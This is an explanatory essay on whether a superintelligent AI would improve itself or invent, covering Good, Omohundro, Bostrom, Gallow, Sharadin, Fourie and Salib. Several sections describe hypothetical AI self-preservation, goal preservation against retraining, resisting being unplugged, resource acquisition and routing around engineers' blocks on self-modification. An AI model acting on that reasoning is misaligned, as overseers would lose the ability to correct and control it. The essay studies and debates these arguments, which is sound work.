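# Would a Superintelligent AI Want to Improve Itself and Invent, and How Would It Choose What to Invent?

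## What the question means and what evidence there is

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas of interest. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have been writing since at least 1959 about what one would do, particularly whether it would improve itself and design new technology. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which has since become a standard example.

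A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might still build a faster computer, even though the metal could have gone into paperclips. The usual explanation is that a faster computer could design better factories, which would produce enough extra paperclips to make up for the metal used. The machine doesn't need to enjoy computing or admire progress. It only has to compare the two plans and find that building the computer yields more paperclips. Sometimes building the computer won't help, such as when a machine has to make just one paperclip by noon.

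### Improving, inventing and choosing what to invent

The paperclip case combines three questions that have different answers. The first is whether the machine would want to improve itself. Self-improvement here means that an AI changes its own code, training, instructions or hardware, or builds a more capable AI, in order to do better at what it does. The resulting system in either case is called a successor. The second question is whether the machine would want to invent, which is broader because an invention such as a new alloy or a vaccine can leave the inventor unchanged. The third is how it would rank the possible inventions, since it can't work on all of them first.

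Self-improvement and invention overlap. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses why an agent might seek better technology, and its first example is a more efficient algorithm that lets a software agent think faster on the same hardware. Such an algorithm is both an invention and a self-improvement. But a machine could also improve itself without inventing anything, by buying more existing chips. Or it could invent wire-bending tools and never change its own code, perhaps because it expects a mistake there to have serious consequences.

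It's easy to overlook the question of how a superintelligence would rank possible inventions. In the earlier paper Bostrom thought it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including very powerful computers, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, self-reproducing interstellar probes, and ways to eliminate ageing and reanimate people frozen after death. This is a reasonable list of what a superintelligence could develop, but predicting what it would develop requires knowing its goal. The paperclip maker, for example, has an obvious use for the computers and the probes, but it's hard to see why it would reanimate people.

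### Goals, utility and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For the paperclip maker, clips are the final goal and the faster computer is instrumental, so if the computer stopped helping, the machine would have no reason left to want it. (The thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

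Economists have a standard way of making this exact. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a chess program that scores each possible future by the number of games it wins there. The agent also has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and Omohundro stressed that beliefs and preferences stay separate and do different jobs. They come together in expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

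$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the outcomes it might have, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is its utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

A machine can want a faster computer even if its utility function never mentions computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine wants only a proof of a certain theorem within ten years. A proof in time has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. If it starts work at once, it gives itself a 40% chance, so the expected utility is 0.40. It could instead spend three years building a faster computer. It thinks this project has an 80% chance of working, after which its chance of a proof would be 70%. If the project fails, it still has seven years on the old hardware and a 30% chance of a proof. The expected utility of building is 0.8 ×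 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so it builds. If the deadline were two years away, the project would finish too late, and a machine with the same goal would start on the proof at once.

To predict what a machine will build, one needs to know its beliefs and circumstances as well as its final goal. Bostrom argued in 2012 that one can't work out the final goal from the fact that the machine is very intelligent. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The intuition is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. If a chess program searches for winning moves and one reverses the sign of its score, it will search just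 as skilfully for ways to lose.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is really worth wanting and would then be motivated to pursue it. One reply relies on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom didn't want his argument to depend on that view. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a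 future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

This reply depends on how intelligence is defined, as Bostrom acknowledged. He allowed that there could be a fuller kind of rationality that would bring certain values with it, but denied that a powerful planner must have it. That seems right as a claim about what is possible, though we can infer much less from it about what is likely. Bostrom also thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but this is a guess about engineering that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and no engineer writes a final goal into their code. What such systems end up pursuing depends on how people train them, and we have to study the systems to find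 out.

### Motives, feelings and assigned tasks

A machine can be said to want something without feeling anything. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) considered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain after all. A homing missile turns when its target moves, and "motive" here only has to mean this sort of steering towards an outcome.

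The field's vocabulary can make an AI's tendencies sound like felt desires. Omohundro uses "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom complained that the word suggests an inner tug that people resist with willpower, and pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, though nobody would call this a drive. "Intrinsic motivation" can mislead in the same way. It means a reward that engineers build into a learning system for novelty, surprise or learning itself, whatever the outside task, and a system can have it whether or not it feels curious.

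The distinction between a machine's own motive and a task that people give it causes more trouble in practice. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, long served as an example in warnings about AI. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The idea possibly goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The people ask only for the proof, and the AI arrives at converting the solar system as a means to it.

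In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all four of his machine checks finished without an error. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, and he guided the search, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person wanted the theorem and set Claude to work on it. Nobody can tell from the proof whether Claude had any preference for this problem over other tasks.

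An aim can be called a machine's own if it keeps guiding the system's choices when no one has assigned it. This test is more useful than asking whether someone put the aim there, since every machine gets its first motives from outside, as people do from their genes and upbringing. If an AI improves its own code only when a user asks, the wish for improvement is the user's, but if it does so during unrelated work or unassigned time, the behavior needs another explanation. The test doesn't settle every case. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose final goal is to serve humanity, and such a machine would have its own reason to carry out people's requests. Researchers call the match between what a system pursues and what its maker, human or machine, wants it to pursue alignment. In a perfectly aligned system, an outside observer would find it hard to tell assigned tasks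 from the system's own motives.

### Good's argument about ability

The most famous argument that machines will improve themselves is almost entirely about their ability to do so. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

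An ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines would cause an explosion only if something set it to designing them. In Good's writings, people usually do this. In a version of the argument published six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the good machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In the 1962 essay, people teach the machine how it is built and then ask it for a larger and more economical one. Good may have assumed that somebody would ask, which is reasonable but is not evidence of what the machine itself would want to do.

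He did notice that a machine might refuse to design a better one. In 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty was easy to get around, because the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. That removes fear of replacement as a reason to refuse, but it assumes that the machine would regard the enlarged version as itself and would bother to grow once permitted.

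Later work on the intelligence explosion has still focused on ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's thesis as a question about growth rates, specifically how much intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. The size of that gain also affects motive, since an agent that maximises expected utility has more reason to improve itself when the gain is larger. But we could know the exact gain and still not know what the machine would want the extra intelligence for.

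### Evidence about a machine that does not exist

Good was unapologetic about speculating because he thought any new endeavour needs speculation alongside theory and experiment, most of all at the start. In 1962, he had guessed that machines of this kind would arrive in 1978.

Philosophical argument can show that something is possible, as the orthogonality thesis does, or expose a missing step, like the one between Good's "could" and his "would". It can also show that a machine with this goal and these beliefs has a reason to build the computer, but not how likely it is that a machine built by a real company will have them.

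Mathematical models serve the same purpose with every assumption written down, so that one can change an assumption and see how the answer changes, as with the deadline in the theorem example. But their idealisations can mislead. For example, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after learning something instead of before. In the standard models it is never negative, but Bostrom noted that this result needs conditions that often fail in reality, such as other agents being unable to see into the agent's mind. Good made a related point about expected utility, which is that a rational agent has to allow for the time and effort its own thinking takes.

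Experiments can identify causes. A researcher can give an AI system the chance to alter itself, then remove the reward or reword the instructions, and see whether it still alters itself. Unlike theorems, these results are about real systems, but those systems are far weaker than a superintelligence. Good raised a similar concern in a note to the 1962 essay, passing on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks could be badly misleading if the networks had too few parts, much as a small model of a machine can behave differently from the full-sized one.

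The remaining evidence comes from observing AI systems at work, where the tasks are hard and the stakes real, but people choose nearly all the aims. People already disagree about what the Riemann proof implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky at length. Yudkowsky called the proof the warning sign that people had named in advance, and expects the methods behind it to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this might be right, but that it was just as possible that the talent doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding, and that such models would still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views are about ability. We would learn more about motive from what the system did with free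 time and a budget that nobody had told it how to spend.

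## Why almost any goal gives a reason to improve and invent

The paperclip maker wants a faster computer only because it would yield more clips. At conferences in 2007 and 2008, Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine this kind of reason to improve itself. His main example was a robot that wants to win at chess, a goal that sounds harmless and seems unrelated to redesigning computers.

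### From scarce resources to self-improvement

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro noted that everything a system does, including thinking, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). A system with more of these resources can better achieve almost any goal. The chess robot needs electricity and processor time to search for good moves, and a machine with the goal of world peace would need them too.

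Waste therefore reduces a system's utility. Omohundro used the word "vulnerability" for a flaw that makes a system use up resources without getting anything it values in return. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles all day and see every leg of the trip as an improvement. Omohundro also recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution leaves flaws like this in place because it only acts on situations that animals encounter, and few birds' ancestors encountered shiny bumpers. A machine that could study its own design might find and fix such a flaw before it did any harm.

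An agent that wants more utility can therefore try to do the same things with fewer resources, which Omohundro called the efficiency drive. It can also look for new subgoals that would raise its utility, which he called the creativity drive. His other two drives are towards staying in existence and acquiring more resources. The efficiency drive leads most directly to self-improvement. For example, a better search algorithm would let the chess robot look further ahead on the same hardware. The creativity drive leads to invention, since the robot might do better with a new way of analysing positions than with a faster version of the old one. Omohundro expected the push to innovate to be strongest in agents with open-ended goals, and he thought that even music, love and poetry could arise this way. He didn't explain how, and it's hard to see how poetry would help the chess robot.

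Self-improvement is especially attractive because its effects last. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient will perform better "forever". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes the point more carefully. A system uses resources once to discover and install an improvement, then benefits for the rest of its life, so it does best to improve early. A bad change can do great harm for the same reason, so Omohundro expected a system to study itself closely before changing anything, partly to avoid altering its goals by accident. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

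Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. If they blocked a robot's access to its own code, the robot would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they made it feel something like nausea at the thought of changing itself, it might build a separate agent to do the improved thinking. A robot averse only to editing its own code would have a reason to do this, but one averse to the existence of any more capable successor would not. Omohundro also mentioned that people were spending $8 billion a year on improving themselves, but this adds little to his argument, because people often want to be fit or clever for its own sake.

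Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claimed that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", though he allowed that a system's top-level goals could override a drive at some cost. This claim is stronger than the argument supports, because waste gives a system a reason to change only if the system already compares futures in which it has changed with futures in which it hasn't. The bird did nothing about its costly flaw for a month because it wasn't comparing possible designs for itself. Omohundro assumed that systems make this comparison when he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

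### Better thinking and better technology

Five years after Omohundro's first talk, Bostrom gave a more cautious version of the argument and treated thinking and technology separately. Cognitive enhancement means becoming more rational or intelligent. Bostrom expected many kinds of agent to want it because it tends to improve their decisions, which makes them more likely to achieve their goals. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs the agent values. For example, an agent that has to build physical things would value engineering methods that let it build a wider range of structures with less material and energy.

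Bostrom then listed circumstances in which an agent would have little use for greater intelligence. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself. Learning takes time and effort, and a larger mind needs more storage and processing. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent's final goal might also involve staying ignorant of something.

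He also disagreed with Omohundro about how thoroughly an agent would correct its own irrationality. If an agent's probabilities don't obey the rules of probability theory, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable to it but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro thought a system would want to remove such vulnerabilities. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro had added a condition that the repair shouldn't take too many resources. If we take that condition seriously, we should expect a superintelligence to keep many harmless flaws.

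New technology also has drawbacks. An agent has to obtain it, learn to use it and make it work with what the agent already has. A technology that is better by ordinary measures may also be bad for a particular agent, because whether it counts as an improvement depends on whose goals we use to judge it. Mechanical looms made cloth more efficiently, but they also made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, and Bostrom pointed out that the weavers who opposed them may have been reasoning well.

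Bostrom thought the case for technology was much stronger for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. It would have a reason to perfect whatever technologies helped it shape the world as it preferred. He thought it might still leave a particular technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, cared too little about the distant future for the investment to be worthwhile, or worried that the technology would threaten the singleton's stability. It would also lack one of the main reasons countries develop weapons, which is that a rival might get them first.

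His most confident claim about cognitive enhancement was about an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Most agents aren't in that position, but this one might be able to decide what happens to the Earth and all the resources reachable from it, so becoming more intelligent could be enormously valuable to it.

People often state the argument without these limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it in 2025 in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". They thought the AIs of the time couldn't remake themselves at will, because those AIs understood the numbers inside themselves no better than we understand our neurons. They expected that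 AIs would probably remake themselves if they ever could, and would correct whatever they themselves counted as flaws. The word "probably" is the only allowance made here for Bostrom's exceptions.

In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it answered that it would like a better memory of past conversations. They gave no weight to self-reports like this, because language models will also report being hungry.

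### How long to spend improving

A simple example shows when improvement is worth the time. Suppose an agent has $H$ days and wants to make as many units of something as possible. It starts out making one unit a day. On any day it can stop production and work on improvement instead, which raises its daily output by 2% from then on. If it improves for the first $t$ days and produces for the rest, its total output is

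$$Q(t) = (H - t)\times 1.02^{\,t}$$

It's best to do all the improving first, since an improvement only helps with the days that come after it. Another day of improvement costs one day of production and makes all the remaining days 2% more productive, so it pays only if enough days remain. Setting the derivative of $Q$ to zero gives

$$H - t = \frac{1}{\ln 1.02} \approx 50.5$$

The agent should therefore improve until about 50 days remain and then produce until the end. (If it can only switch at the end of a day, it breaks even on one more day of improvement when exactly 51 days are left.)

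| Days available | Days spent improving | Units made | Units made without improving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 9 | 61 | 60 |
| 100 | 49 | 135 | 100 |
| 200 | 149 | 975 | 200 |

The agent has the same goal in every row, but how long it should spend improving depends on how many days it has. With 40 days it shouldn't improve at all, because one day of improvement would leave it 39 days at 1.02 units each, or 39.78 units, slightly fewer than the 40 it could make by starting at once. With 100 days it should spend almost half its time improving, and with 200 days nearly three quarters.

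The 2% could come from faster code or a better wire-bending tool, because the calculation depends only on the rate of output. The argument therefore applies equally to self-improvement and invention, but we can't infer from it which one the agent would choose.

The results depend heavily on how much each day of improvement raises output. If the gain were 1% instead of 2%, the agent would need about 100 days left for improvement to be worthwhile, and an agent with 100 days would just start producing. The example also assumes that each 2% applies to all the earlier gains, as in compound interest. If each day of improvement only added a fixed 0.02 units to daily output, the agent with 200 days would improve for 75 of them and make about 313 units instead of 975. If the gains compounded forever and there were no deadline, the agent would always do better by improving for one more day, so it would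 never make anything. Real improvements presumably get harder to find, so the agent would eventually start producing.

The type of goal also affects how much reason an agent has to improve. Suppose the agent with 100 days only has to make 80 units, and extra units are worth nothing. It can make them at its original speed with 20 days to spare. If it has to make 120, it can't succeed without improving.

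An agent with a small target could still have a reason to acquire more resources after reaching it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent still can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could use extra resources to check repeatedly, and each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. If nothing else would give it higher expected utility, it would keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. One could add that it would also have a reason to invent better measuring instruments.

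This is correct, but even a very small downside to checking is enough to make the agent stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded and that each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by half a percentage point, but the tenth adds only about a thousandth of a point. If each check were as bad for the agent as losing a hundredth of a point of confidence, it would stop after six. Bostrom himself stated the condition that acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. So the paperclip example shows that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behavior, but not that agents with limited goals will usually behave like this.

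### Goals about the world

The agent in the example cares about how much it has made by the end, but not every goal is about outcomes like this, and some AI systems may not have goals about the outside world at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, makes this objection to Omohundro's chess robot. A chess program searches through positions reachable by legal moves, and its goal has meaning only within that search. More computing power lets it search further through the same positions. It will never discover that it should buy a faster processor, because its search includes only chess moves.

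The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's example relies on assumptions he leaves unstated. His robot has a utility function that counts the games it wins in the actual future, and it can consider actions such as buying chess books, hiring tutors or resisting someone who tries to unplug it. To do this, it needs a model of the world that includes itself, its hardware and the people around it. The objection doesn't apply to such a system, and Responsible Intelligent Systems went on to raise the case of programs with a larger search space. Being very good at a task doesn't prove that an AI has goals about the world, so we have to find out whether a particular AI has them.

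Two robots that play chess equally well can also want different things. Omohundro considered a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make this number as large as possible, it can change the number directly instead of playing chess. It would then have no use for a better chess algorithm, although it might still want a larger register. A robot that wants to win actual games has no reason to change the number. If a robot's only aim were to play the move a particular grandmaster would have played, it would have some reason to become better at predicting the grandmaster, but none to become better at winning.

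### How many goals is "almost any"?

The examples so far were hand-picked, and anyone defending or attacking the argument can choose goals that suit their case. To settle whether almost any goal gives a reason to improve, we need a way to count goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proposed one in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. Her desires are a function $D$ that gives a number to every possible world, where a world is a complete way things might turn out, including Sia's own choices. He supposed that $D$ is drawn at random from all such functions. Before the draw, we expect the same value $\mu$ for every world. Each value is as likely to fall a given distance above $\mu$ as below it, and how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

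Gallow proved that under these conditions, for any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely reverse, which we get by replacing each world's value $D(W)$ with $2\mu - D(W)$. If the original desires make building a faster computer better than starting work at once, the reversed desires make starting at once better.

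When Sia has more than two options, she becomes more likely to choose some than others. If the values follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose options with predictable results. The expected utility of an option with many possible results averages over all of them, so it tends to fall near the middle and is less often the highest. Gallow noted that this might count slightly against self-improvement, because Sia can't be sure what she will choose once she is smarter. He also found that Sia tends to choose options that leave more choices open later and, in many simple cases, to keep her existing desires. He found no general tendency towards self-improvement or better technology.

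Gallow also rejected the usual argument's assumption that anything useful to have is worth pursuing. He would find it helpful to be a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time she spends improving herself only delays the milk. Likewise, the agent with 40 days would benefit from being given a 2% higher output, but it shouldn't spend a day getting it.

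Some people have replied to Gallow that improvement would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He answered that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is making an assumption about its desires. This answer seems too hasty when the downside is lost time. Suppose the agent in the production example could find a 2% improvement in an hour instead of a day, while its rate of production stayed the same. Finding the improvement would then increase its total output as long as more than about two days remained, whatever it was making. But a superintelligence may already have made all the easy improvements, so we can't assume that the next one will be quick.

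A defender's best objection is to the assumption that Sia's desires are drawn at random. The draw's independence condition means that if we learn Sia loves a world with a billion paperclips, we should have no idea whether she also likes one with a billion and one. But wanting paperclips, in the ordinary sense, involves liking similar worlds to similar degrees, and desires drawn Gallow's way almost never have that pattern. Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow acknowledged that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he set this aside because he was testing a claim that is supposed to hold even when we know nothing about the AI's desires.

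A defender can also use one of Gallow's own findings. Suppose Sia can stay as she is, which leads to one certain result, or improve herself, after which she can choose any of ten results. Even if all eleven have independent random values, the best one requires improvement in ten cases out of eleven. This argument works whenever improvement gives her more results to choose from. But Gallow showed that the same tendency to favor options that lead to more choices could even make Sia prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option, if surviving would give her another choice and the safe option would end the game.

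So Gallow's theorem refutes the claim that improvement is a good idea for most mathematically possible goals. It doesn't settle whether improvement is a good idea for most of the goals that people are likely to build into machines, a question Gallow thought needed empirical work.

### Improving instead of doing what?

Whether an action helps with a goal depends on what the agent would do otherwise. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin made this point central to his 2024 criticism, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He considered several ways of using a single fixed baseline to measure whether an action promotes a goal, and found that each gives absurd answers. Suppose you have applied for a job and will certainly get it unless you do something, such as asking about your application. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but if we compare every action with doing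 nothing, then doing nothing can never count as helping. Sharadin concluded that we should always compare two particular actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B.

Sharadin applied this to the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. The premise is plausible when the alternative is acquiring none, but that isn't alarming unless those are the agent's only options. It would be more alarming if the premise also held when the alternative is acquiring moderate amounts, but Sharadin denied that it does. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, you are as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and if you want to be middle class, the million may get in the way.

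Sharadin's comparison is about resources, but it also applies to self-improvement. For the agent with 40 days, spending a day improving is better than spending it idle, since it would make 39.78 units instead of 39, but worse than spending it on production, which would bring the total to 40. For the agent with 100 days, improving at the start is better than either. Someone who defends the claim that almost any goal gives a reason to improve can accept all of this, since an agent that maximises expected utility already compares each action with every alternative. The remaining disagreement is about how many goals are like buying gum and how many are like calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

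Sharadin replied that nobody had shown that a superintelligence would be likely to have an open-ended goal, such as calculating pi. He also argued that even if extreme resources would be more useful for such a goal, trying to get them is harder and can fail in worse ways than trying to get a moderate amount, so the moderate plan might still be better.

The second reply matters less for self-improvement than for the danger Sharadin had in mind, because an agent that calculates pi and chooses a moderate upgrade over an extreme one has still improved itself. The first reply is harder to answer, because it needs evidence about the goals of real systems. It would help the defender if companies mostly wanted AIs for long projects in which more output is always better, but many requests are more like the one for a stick of gum. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips helps only a little here, because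 a gum buyer who wants the gum right now has no time for repeated checking.

### Goals that people impose

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), Willem Fourie questions whether these reasons belong to the machine. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have their own ends, from artefacts, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. An oak grows by its nature, but a wooden bed is for sleeping because people make and use it for that. Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from its design, training and use.

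Given an end, though, some means become necessary, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If people want a house, for example, they need bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. Fourie argues that instrumental goals arise in AI systems in the same way, when people impose an end that the system pursues over a long period in a particular environment. Fourie also allows for accidents, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for another purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and the computers it runs on might combine to produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal, even though the system's end did not require it.

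Fourie therefore accepts most of Omohundro's conclusion but denies that the goals belong to the machine in the way that growing belongs to the oak. A defender can reply that the argument works for any end that guides the system's choices, wherever that end came from. "Necessity" also seems too strong for improvement. The agent with 100 days can make 100 units without improving, and it improves because doing so gets it 35 more. Improvement would be necessary only if its target were above 100 units.

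Fourie's account suggests shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or protect itself. The production example suggests that this would also discourage self-improvement, since an agent that plans only 40 days ahead has no reason to take even one day off for it. But Fourie also pointed out that people impose different ends at different levels, and that the ends of a training process, a deployed system and an institution may not match. A company that gives an AI a series of 40-day jobs may be planning ten years ahead, which would give it a good reason to order the improvements that the AI had no reason to make.

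## Why an AI might decline to improve itself

In the production example, each day of improvement made the agent faster without changing its goal. Real improvements might change the goal too. If retraining turned a paperclip maker into a very fast staple maker, it would have made more paperclips by staying slow. An agent that cares about the future therefore has a reason to keep its present goals, and sometimes that is a reason not to improve itself.

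### Keeping the same goal

An agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if its later self still has them. Bostrom called this reason for preserving goals goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals. He thought that for software, keeping the goal matters more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as something else keeps pursuing the same goal.

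*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action if it can foresee that the action would alter that function. "Never" goes too far, because a paperclip maker would end up with far more paperclips if it accepted a slight interest in staples in return for working ten times as fast.

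Bostrom described four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. If others can inspect its goals, it might get better deals by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises. It could also have reason to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, it might delete a part of its utility function that almost never matters, because storing that part may use more resources than it is worth.

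*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, self-preservation may help with one of them but not with the whole set, so we need to know how much weight each goal has. The same is true of goal preservation. An AI that wants to make paperclips, but wants even more to do what its developers ask, would let them retrain it to make staples.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is only about means. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a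 friend's cake. She didn't fail to take suitable means to her goal on Monday, because nobody had offered her any cake. She didn't fail on Tuesday either, because by then she no longer had the goal.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thought Marian would be irrational when she decided not to press it, since she still wants a blue wall at that point and needs to press the button to get one. Southan answered that Marian never fails at a goal she still has, because she no longer wants a blue wall by the time she fails to paint one.

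Another participant wrote the disagreement in symbols. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is how the agent values states now, and $V_t$ is how it will value them at time $t$. If Marian maximises the sum with $V_0$, a blue wall on Tuesday counts even if she no longer wants it by then, so she presses the button. If she maximises the sum with $V_t$, she does best to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as leaving the wall as it is.

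Southan rejected both formulas as descriptions of the argument, and granted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan claimed only that dropping the goal isn't irrational, which leaves open what an AI would do. The critic seems to be right about agents that judge the future by their present utility function, and a theorem about self-modifying agents depends on the same assumption. But an AI might not work this way, and one that didn't would have less reason to avoid an improvement that changed its goals.

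### A successor as a competitor

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, made the fullest case that an AI would decline. He started from the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. According to that argument, a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, AIs with many different goals would seek power and resources, and nobody knows how to make sure that an AI has the goals its maker intended. Salib pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on the maker being human, so if it is right, an AI that builds a more capable AI faces as much danger from it as people do.

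In his simplest case, a paperclip AI builds a separate, more powerful successor and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel collector begins to dismantle the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on, and destroys the paperclip AI when the paperclip AI tries to disable it.

An AI might decline to build a more capable successor even if it could give the successor its own objective function, the rule that scores an AI's behavior during training. Suppose each machine scores points only for the paperclips it makes itself. The successor could then raise its score by taking the original's steel, which would make it a rival to the original.

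The two systems could instead share one objective function, with the same code on the same hardware giving both the same score. Salib thought even this wouldn't be enough, because of goal misgeneralization. This happens when an AI learns in training to pursue something that was merely correlated with a high score. In one experiment he described, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment, where each chest took one key. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more reward. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

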